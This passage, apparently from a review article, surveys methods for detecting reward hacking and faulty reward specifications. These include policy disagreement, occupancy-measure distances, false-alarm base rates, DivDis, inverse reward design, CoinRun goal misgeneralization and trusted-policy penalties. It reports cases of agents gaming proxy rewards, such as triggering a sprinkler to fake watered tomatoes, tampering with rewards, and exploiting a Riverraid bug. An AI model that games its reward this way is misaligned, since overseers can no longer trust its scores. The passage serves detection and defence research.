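A detector could also score well by picking up network size alone. In these tasks, the problematic behaviour tends to appear in larger networks, the trusted policy is a smaller one, and larger networks may choose differently from small ones for harmless reasons. A fair test would compare the detector with a baseline that only counts parameters.

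The biggest limitation here is that all five rewards in Polynomaly are faulty. An acceptable policy is one that behaved well despite a faulty reward, so a designer who inspected the reward after a "false alarm" would have found a real fault. The benchmark gives some idea of how often distance flags an acceptable policy, but it can't show how often disagreement would cast suspicion on a sound reward.

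### Where policies go, and what they choose

Polynomaly's detectors compare policies by the actions they choose, and small differences in action can lead to very different outcomes. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) tested whether comparing occupancy measures works better, using three of Pan and colleagues' simulators and the grid where a sprinkler makes all the tomatoes look watered. They reported the results in *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, the first version of their paper on correlated proxies.

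An example on a tomato grid shows why occupancy might help. It compares three policies: a trusted one, a better one that waters more tomatoes, and one that heads for the sprinkler. The sprinkler policy is closer to the trusted policy when they are compared by their actions, but the better policy is closer when they are compared by occupancy, because it and the trusted policy both spend most of their time watering tomatoes.

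For the main test, the researchers divided each training run into ten segments. They counted a segment as reward hacking if the policy had a higher proxy reward than the trusted policy but a lower true reward. They then tested how well each kind of distance from the trusted policy predicted reward hacking. They couldn't add up occupancies over every situation, so they trained a second network to tell the two policies' situations and actions apart, and used its scores to estimate the distance between occupancies.

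| Simulator | AUROC, occupancy distance | AUROC, action distance |
|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Traffic | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Glucose | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| COVID | 0.94 | 0.82 |

Occupancy distance was the better predictor in every simulator, and by a wide margin for glucose. But the high figures are partly due to the choice of policies. The researchers took the segments from runs in which they had penalised distance from the trusted policy, with strengths ranging from negligible to very strong. A strong penalty makes the policy nearly copy the trusted one, so it is both close and harmless, while a weak penalty leaves it free to hack the reward and end up far away. These extremes are easy to tell apart. The hard cases are good policies that differ a lot from the trusted one, and the collection may contain few of them.

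Results on the merging task suggest that a detector's AUROC on one collection of policies is a poor guide to its performance on another. Both groups of researchers tested action distance on this task, with speed as the proxy for commuting time. The AUROC was between 52.7 and 71.4 percent in Polynomaly and 98 percent in the later study. The trusted policies and the distance formulas also differed, so the mix of policies may not explain the whole gap.

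A perfect AUROC means that some threshold separates the hacking segments from the rest, but a designer still needs labels to find it. Laidlaw and colleagues faced a similar problem when choosing how strongly to penalise distance. They tried a rule that doesn't use the true reward, which was to pick the strength at which the distance falls most sharply. With a penalty on the occupancy of situations and actions, this rule gave the best strength in the traffic simulator. In the glucose simulator, it led to a true reward of about −182,000, far worse than the −49,000 from the best strength and the trusted policy's −73,000.

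The glucose simulator also shows how much the labels depend on the stated objective. Pan and colleagues treated health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true objective, while Laidlaw and colleagues did the reverse. A policy that gives plenty of insulin could therefore count as a failure in one study and a success in the other, even though its distance from any given policy stayed the same.

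For language models, the choice between the two distances usually makes no difference. A model's answer consists of the words it has chosen, so only one sequence of choices can produce any given text, and the researchers prove that the two Kullback–Leibler distances are then equal. Designers who compare language models will need another way to tell important differences from trivial ones.

### A larger set of labelled cases

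*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) gives a firmer estimate of error rates because it has many more labelled cases, although it combines detectors rather than comparing policies. Experts labelled 2,156 training episodes from 15 environments and five learning algorithms, and judged that 21.3 percent involved reward hacking.

The first version of the study used six detectors, each for a different kind of failure, such as tampering with the reward or a growing gap between proxy and true reward. Together they had a precision of 78.4 percent and a recall of 81.7 percent. The revised version, from January 2026, instead describes the method as altering something that should not matter, such as formatting or a quirk of the simulated physics, and checking whether the score changes. It reports the same precision and recall on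 the same number of episodes. On 1,200 labelled answers from language models, precision was 74.2 percent and recall 78.6 percent.

About 459 of the 2,156 training episodes involved hacking, and the detectors caught about 375 of them. If those 375 made up 78.4 percent of the flagged episodes, the detectors also flagged about 103 of the 1,697 sound episodes, a false positive rate of about 6 percent.

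A designer who has only a proxy reward could not expect to match this result, because at least one of the checks tracks the correlation between proxy and true reward, which requires some measurement of the true objective. The study also evaluates single episodes rather than whether a reward is sound.

Shihab and colleagues looked at a different kind of disagreement, between detectors. In a larger set of episodes, 18.3 percent were flagged by only one or two of the six detectors. Many of these were subtle or emerging forms of hacking that fitted no single category. The researchers don't use this set to measure accuracy because the detectors themselves produced its labels.

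### Why most warnings may be false

The share of warnings that are right depends on how common faulty rewards are, as well as on the test's accuracy. Suppose 5 percent of rewards are faulty, and a test catches 80 percent of them while wrongly flagging 20 percent of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 rewards, 50 are faulty, and the test flags 40 of those. It also flags 190 of the 950 sound rewards. So 40 of the 230 warnings are right, or about 17 percent.

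In general, if a share b of rewards is faulty, the test catches a share t of them, and its false positive rate is f, then

share of warnings that are right = bt / [bt + (1 − b)f]

The table keeps t at 80 percent and varies the other two.

| Share of rewards that are faulty | Right, with 20% false positives | Right, with 5% | Right, with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 14% | 45% |
| 5% | 17% | 46% | 81% |
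| 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 50% | 80% | 94% | 99% |

Researchers usually test detectors on collections where faults are common, as in the lower rows. In Polynomaly, just over half of the policies are problematic. If the detectors in Shihab and colleagues' study kept the same recall and false positive rate but only 5 percent of episodes involved hacking, their precision would fall from 78 to about 41 percent. Shihab and colleagues estimate that a stricter threshold could raise precision on their own data to between 85 and 90 percent while lowering recall to between 65 and 70 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, the false positive rate would be about 2.6 percent, and precision at a base rate of 5 percent would be about 58 percent.

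Nobody knows what share of real rewards is faulty, and it surely varies. A reward that a team has used for years in one simulator is less likely to be faulty than a new judge for a language model. A designer can account for this by working in odds. If a test catches 80 percent of faulty rewards and wrongly flags 20 percent of sound ones, a warning multiplies the odds of a fault by 80/20, or 4. Odds of 1 to 19 become 4 to 19, which is the same 17 percent. If the designer already thought a fault as likely as not, the same warning would raise the probability to 80 percent.

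In the first example, the test gives no warning for 770 rewards, and 10 of those are faulty. A designer who sees no disagreement could therefore lower their estimated probability of a fault from 5 to 1.3 percent. This result depends on the invented catch rate of 80 percent. If all the training runs exploit the same flaw, the catch rate may be close to zero, and seeing no disagreement would hardly change the odds.

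Checking more often also produces more false alarms. If a designer compares policies at ten points in training, and each check has an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40 percent. Adding policies has the same effect if the rule is to investigate whenever any one of them stands out. If 2 percent of training runs produce an odd policy for reasons unrelated to the reward, the chance of getting at least one is 33 percent with twenty policies and 87 percent with a hundred. The designer should therefore measure the false positive rate with the same number of policies and checks as in the actual test.

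### Measuring the false positive rate

To estimate how often disagreement flags a sound reward, researchers need control tasks where they know the reward is sound. The simplest way to create one is to train policies directly on the true objective in a simulator that can calculate it. Laidlaw and colleagues have already done this for comparison, training policies on the true reward with five seeds in each of their four simulators. Measuring how much the five policies in each simulator differ would provide four controls with little extra work.

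The procedure would then be as follows:

1. Collect control tasks that resemble the task in question, including how many good solutions they have.
2. In each one, train as many policies as in the real case, with the same variation in seeds, network sizes and starting models, and apply the same reward margin.
3. Measure disagreement in each control task and choose a threshold that few of them exceed.
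4. Apply the threshold to new control tasks. The share that it flags is the estimated false positive rate.

The last step needs new tasks because a threshold always looks good on the data that someone used to choose it.

Each control task counts once, however many policies the researchers train on it, because the test produces one result per reward. Precise estimates therefore require many control tasks. If 4 out of 20 control tasks set off a false alarm, the estimated false positive rate is 20 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 44 percent. If 5 percent of rewards are faulty and the test catches 80 percent of them, the share of warnings that are correct could be anywhere from 9 to 42 percent. With 20 false alarms in 100 control tasks, that share would be between about 13 and 25 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the false positive rate is below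 5 percent, a designer would need 59 control tasks with no false alarms.

A fixed threshold would not work for all tasks, because some sound rewards allow much more variety than others. The 252 harmless paths across the 6×6 grid are 0.74 apart on average, while a task with only one good solution might give a distance near 0. Disagreement has to be compared with the ordinary spread between seeds, which is how much policies differ when only the seed changes.

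A designer can easily test whether some other change, such as network size, has altered behaviour. Suppose the designer trains five small networks and five large ones on the same reward, measures the average distance between networks of different sizes, and subtracts the average distance between networks of the same size. Ten networks can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways. If size made no difference, each division would be equally likely to give the largest result, so the division by size would do so by chance less than 1 percent of the time. In the merging task, where small networks merge and large ones stop, the division by size probably would give the largest result. This would show that behaviour depends on size, but not that the large networks are at fault.

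The ordinary spread is harder to establish when the policies differ only in their seeds. If a faulty reward makes half the policies tamper with it and half do the task, the spread between seeds already includes the effect of the fault, and a designer who treated that spread as normal would dismiss the warning. The baseline then has to come from policies trained on a sound reward, in the same environment if possible.

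Controls also need rechecking as training improves. Two of the rewards that looked harmless in Pan and colleagues' study were for Riverraid, where larger networks did not lower the true reward. But longer training did lower it under the reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement. Under the reward that penalised shooting, some policies exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulator kept running, which earned them a high reward for surviving without firing. Someone who had listed both rewards as sound based only on network size would have counted some correct warnings as false alarms.

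A stricter test would pair each sound reward with a faulty version in the same environment and measure how often the faulty one produces more disagreement. The AUROC would be 50 percent on pairs whose members produce exactly the same disagreement, such as the harmless grid and the one with the forgotten fragile object.

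## How can a harmless difference be told from a fault in the reward?

Disagreement between high-reward policies can't by itself show whether the reward is at fault. On the 6×6 grid, the robots behaved the same whether or not the designer had forgotten a fragile object, and Afrin and Shihab's proof that scores can't reveal a shared error leads to a similar conclusion for ensembles. The missing information has to come from outside the reward, nearly always from a person. Because that person's time is limited, much of the work is choosing what to ask.

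### Showing people where policies differ

*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) describes an algorithm that picks situations to show a reviewer. It runs one policy and checks at every step what a second policy would do. When the second policy would act differently, the algorithm lets it take over for a few steps, records where it ends up, and then resumes the first policy's run. It then repeats the process with the roles swapped.

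Many of the differences the algorithm finds are trivial. For example, two cars may overtake on different sides and end up in the same place. The algorithm therefore uses both policies' estimates of future reward to compare the situations they reach after a few steps. It turns the five differences with the largest gaps in estimated reward into video clips.

In one experiment, 74 people judged which of two agents played the video game Frogger better. Those who saw clips of the agents' differences did significantly better on all three pairs of agents than those who saw separate highlights of each agent. In a second experiment, 45 people had to identify the dominant traits of simulated drivers, and the clips gave a clear advantage in only one comparison.

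This ranking is a poor way to find a forgotten requirement, because the policies learned their estimates from the same reward that may be faulty. After the same number of steps, any two shortest paths across the grid are equally far from the corner, so accurate estimates would give them equal value. A path that broke the object would rank no higher than one that missed it. Watching randomly chosen paths would work better here, since a reviewer who watched five would have a 96 percent chance of seeing at least one collision.

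### Asking about cases that separate the candidates

A reviewer's answers help only if the candidates differ in a way that matters. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces DivDis, a method that first creates such candidates and then chooses between them. The paper applies it to classifiers rather than policies. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier could learn to recognise either the animal or the background. Testing it on a single photograph of a cow in the desert would show which it had learned.

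DivDis works in two stages:

1. Train one network with several output layers, called heads. Every head must label the training photographs correctly. On a second set of photographs, which have no labels and include unusual combinations, training also reduces the mutual information between the heads' answers, so that one head's answer reveals little about another's.
2. Rank the unlabelled photographs by how much the heads disagree, ask a person to label the top few (16 by default), and keep the head that gets the most right.

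Training the heads to give opposite answers would not be enough, because a head that always contradicted another could be using the same feature.

Lee and colleagues tested this on bird photographs in which every waterbird in the training set appeared over water and every landbird over land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, DivDis was right 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 36.0 percent for two separately trained networks with the same selection step. The selection step was of little use when both networks had learned to rely on the background. In an easier test, where each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, one label was enough to pick the better head.

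DivDis needs some changes before it can be used on policies. A reviewer may be happy with either of two routes, whereas a photograph has one correct label, so the designer should offer "either" as an answer to identify harmless differences. The reviewer also needs to be able to reject every candidate, since all of them may be bad. DivDis considers only alternatives that fit the training data, so a version for policies would consider only those with high reward. It would not propose a policy that finishes the CoastRunners race, because that policy would score too low.

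### Treating the reward as evidence

The reward itself contains information about what its designer wanted, if one knows the circumstances in which they wrote it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the environment they have in mind. If w is a candidate for the true reward and w̃ is the reward the designer wrote, then

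P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × the average value, under w, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in that environment)

A larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each candidate w.

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a designer expects a robot to meet only grass and dirt, so the reward doesn't mention lava. No weight on lava would have changed the robot's behaviour in that environment, so the written reward gives no evidence about whether lava is safe. The robot therefore treats lava as possibly very bad and plans for the worst plausible candidate reward. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes two ways to do this, maximising the worst-case reward either for each state or for a whole run. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the per-state version more robust.

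In simulations, the robot touched lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when the designer had built no lava detector. The robot did less well when its sensor readings were first processed by a classifier that had never seen lava.

The method's result for the grid with the fragile object depends on when the object appeared. Suppose that the true penalty for hitting it is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the designer could have written either a reward that leaves out the object or one that makes robots avoid it. Let β = 10.

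- If the object was not there when the designer wrote the reward, both rewards would have produced the same behaviour. The probability that hitting the object matters stays at 50 percent, and a cautious robot avoids it.
- If the object was there all along, a designer who cared would very probably have penalised hitting it, because 48 percent of the shortest paths do. The probability that it matters falls to 1.7 percent, and the robot has little reason to go around.

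Inverse reward design assumes that the designer has approximately solved the problem for the training environment, so it protects against novelties better than against oversights. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps this assumption. Caution also has a drawback, since a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to improving the method.

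Mechergui and Sreedharan give an algorithm for asking such questions. They assume that the robot knows what the user believes about the environment, and that those beliefs may be wrong. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. In the environment as the user imagines it, find all the policies that are best under the written reward.
2. List the places that none of these policies visits, which the user may want the robot to avoid, and the places that all of them visit, which the user may want it to reach.
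3. In the real environment, look for a policy that respects both lists.
4. If there is none, ask the user about the places causing the conflict ("Do I need to avoid this?"), update the lists and try again.

On grids of up to 12×12 cells, the algorithm asked between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, depending on the task, and took less than four minutes. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which could not ask questions, violated between 0.9 and 6 of the user's expectations on average. A program that knew the right answers stood in for the user, so the experiment did not test how well people would answer.

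Every cell of the 6×6 grid lies on some shortest path, so if the designer knows the map but has forgotten that the object matters, the list of places to avoid is empty and the algorithm doesn't query the designer. If the designer wrongly believes that a wall blocks the object's cell, that cell goes on the list, and the robot takes one of the 132 paths that miss it. The algorithm can correct for mistaken beliefs about the environment, but it lets the robot hit an object that the designer knew about and didn't mention.

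Comparing policies could help a designer notice an object they hadn't thought of beforehand, because they would see one robot hit it and another go around it.

### Competing interpretations in CoinRun

Comparing the CoinRun agents would have given no warning, because they consistently ran past the moved coin. Langosco and colleagues also examined the network, in which one part chooses actions and another estimates future reward. When they made the end wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, although the estimates were highest just before the wall. A visible coin made no significant difference to the estimates. A designer who used the estimates to decide which behaviours mattered would not have learned that the coin was important.

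Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained rival interpretations of the reward in *CoinRun*. Their agent learned on the usual levels, then explored 50 levels with moved coins without receiving any reward. An algorithm called ACE compared images from the two sets of levels and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. The researchers then either trained an agent on the average of the two rewards or had a person choose between two images, each showing success under one candidate reward.

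| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Average of the two candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| Candidate chosen by a person | 71.70% |

An agent that only runs right collects the coin in more than half the levels, so the fairest measure is the improvement over that baseline. The improvement was 3.6 points for ordinary training and 16.2 points after a person chose between two candidates. That single choice helped a lot because the two candidates happened to match the two goals in question.

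The final agent still missed the coin in 28 percent of levels. ACE is also proprietary, so other teams can't easily check why it found those two candidates. Langosco and colleagues' remedy, moving the coin in a few training levels, is easier when the designer already knows what the agents are confusing.

Recent work makes it easier to guess which interpretations to test. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross in a maze, some of them on two goals in turn. They then had each agent choose between two objects, using 276 pairs. If an agent has stable preferences, a single score for each object should predict its choices. For example, an agent that picks a cross over a ring 73 percent of the time, and a ring over a diamond equally often, should pick the cross over the diamond 88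 percent of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs.

This lets designers distinguish policies with different goals from policies that are merely erratic. A preference from the first stage of training often survived the second, and reversing the stages could change the agents' final goals. Brown and Young developed a simple model that predicts such preferences from the sequence of training goals.

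But the predictions may not carry over to other tasks. Shape usually influenced these agents' choices more than colour did, whereas Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and found that it chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure how well a policy achieves a suspected alternative goal to tell whether it is pursuing that goal or simply performing badly. In one game, an agent earns reward by opening chests with keys, and their test levels have at most three chests within reach. An agent carrying more than three keys is probably pursuing keys for their own sake.

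### Letting agents ask for help

An agent could also ask for help when it is unsure, so the designer wouldn't have to find the doubtful cases. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tried this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). The mentor was another agent, trained on levels where the coin had been moved. The learner, trained only with the coin at the end, handed a step over to the mentor whenever its uncertainty about what to do passed a threshold.

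Help improved the results, but the learner mostly asked for it too late, at the far wall after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than asking when uncertain, and about as well as using a detector for unusual images.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained controllers to decide when to ask, this time using the levels with moved coins. A controller that saw the raw image asked in 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. A controller that saw only the learner's internal features asked in 6.1 percent of steps when the coin was visible and 13.4 percent when it wasn't, and tended to ask near ledges. The learner probably didn't represent the coin at all and so couldn't be uncertain about it.

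The experiment didn't penalize getting help, but *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) subtracted a penalty for every step that an expert took over. It compared 23 methods in 19 environments. No method ranked first in more than three environments, and asking for help at random still performed surprisingly well.

In DivDis, by contrast, choosing the cases its heads disagreed on most took fewer labels than choosing at random. This is probably because the heads had learned different features, while the CoinRun learner could choose cases only by its own uncertainty. A designer who isn't sure that the policies differ in the right way should probably have the reviewer check some random cases too.

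### Staying close to a trusted policy

If people have already approved one policy, the designer can penalise others for departing from it. Shihab and colleagues prove what this does when the trusted policy also earns the best possible reward, V*. Let TV be the total variation distance between a policy's occupancy measure and the trusted policy's. The penalised value is

V(π) − λ × TV

The trusted policy has no distance from itself, so its penalised value is V*. Suppose the designer accepts any policy whose penalised value is at most α lower. Then V(π) − λ × TV ≥ V* − α. Since V(π) can't exceed V*, it follows that

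TV ≤ α/λ

A stronger penalty therefore leaves fewer policies around the trusted one. Shihab and colleagues counted the paths that remain on the 6×6 grid with α = 0.01, using a trusted path that goes all the way right, then all the way down. The last column adds the fragile object from the earlier example.

| Penalty λ | Largest distance allowed | Paths left | Paths left that hit the object |
|---|---|---|---|
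| 0 | No limit | 252 | 120 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 252 | 120 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 16 | 1 |
| 0.03 | 0.33 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

The result looks good because the trusted path misses the object. Suppose instead that someone had approved a path that hits the object by going right twice, down twice, right three times and down three times. A penalty of 0.05 would then leave four paths, three of which hit the object, and a penalty of 0.10 would leave only the approved path. Disagreement would fall to zero with either trusted path, so its disappearance doesn't show whether the trusted policy is right. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that the reference must be trustworthy, and the same condition applies to the trusted policies in Polynomaly.

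The theorem also doesn't cover a reward function that gives bad behaviour a higher reward than the trusted policy. In version (c) of the grid, the reward is 2 for holding the button and 1 for reaching the corner, and the distance between the two behaviours is 1. The penalty would have to exceed 1, ten times the strongest in the table, before the trusted path scored higher.

A trusted policy is therefore most useful when people have checked it in the situations that matter, because the penalty preserves anything they overlooked.

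### A worked example

Suppose a designer trains ten robots from each of two starting models, A and B, to carry laundry across a room laid out like the 6×6 grid. Nine of the robots from model A cross a particular cell, but only two from model B do.

**Is the difference larger than seed noise?** If the starting model made no difference, a gap this large would appear in a given cell about 0.5 percent of the time. But if the designer found it by searching all 36 cells, the chance of at least one such gap could be nearly 20 percent. The designer should therefore train ten new robots from each model and check only that cell. If the gap disappears, it was probably noise.

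One test is whether the difference changes an outcome anyone cares about. Suppose two policies for a laundry robot differ in whether they cross a certain cell of the floor. The designer films a run of each to the end, with the whole room in view. Both robots deliver the laundry on time, but the one that crosses the cell knocks over a vase. Someone who lives in the house then chooses "this one", "that one", "either" or "neither". Here the resident chooses the run that leaves the vase standing, which suggests a fault in the reward. If the cell had contained only a different floor tile, the resident would probably have chosen "either", and the designer could have recorded the difference as harmless.

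The designer can test whether breaking the vase affects the reward, without reading the code, by scoring the same run twice, once with the vase intact and once with it broken. The result suggests where the fault lies.

| Effect of the broken vase on the score | Likely fault | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| None | The reward is underspecified | Add the vase to the reward |
| The score rises | The reward is misspecified, or something has tampered with it | Correct the reward or protect the scoring system |
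| The score falls, but few training rooms contained a vase | The training situations did not teach the intended goal | Add rooms with vases |
| The score falls, and many training rooms contained a vase | The penalty is too small, or training has not found the best policy | Check the penalty, then train for longer |

In this case the score doesn't change, so the designer adds a penalty for breaking the vase and trains new robots. These robots may still disagree about the route, because 132 shortest paths avoid the vase and earn the same reward, but they should no longer disagree about whether to cross the vase's cell.
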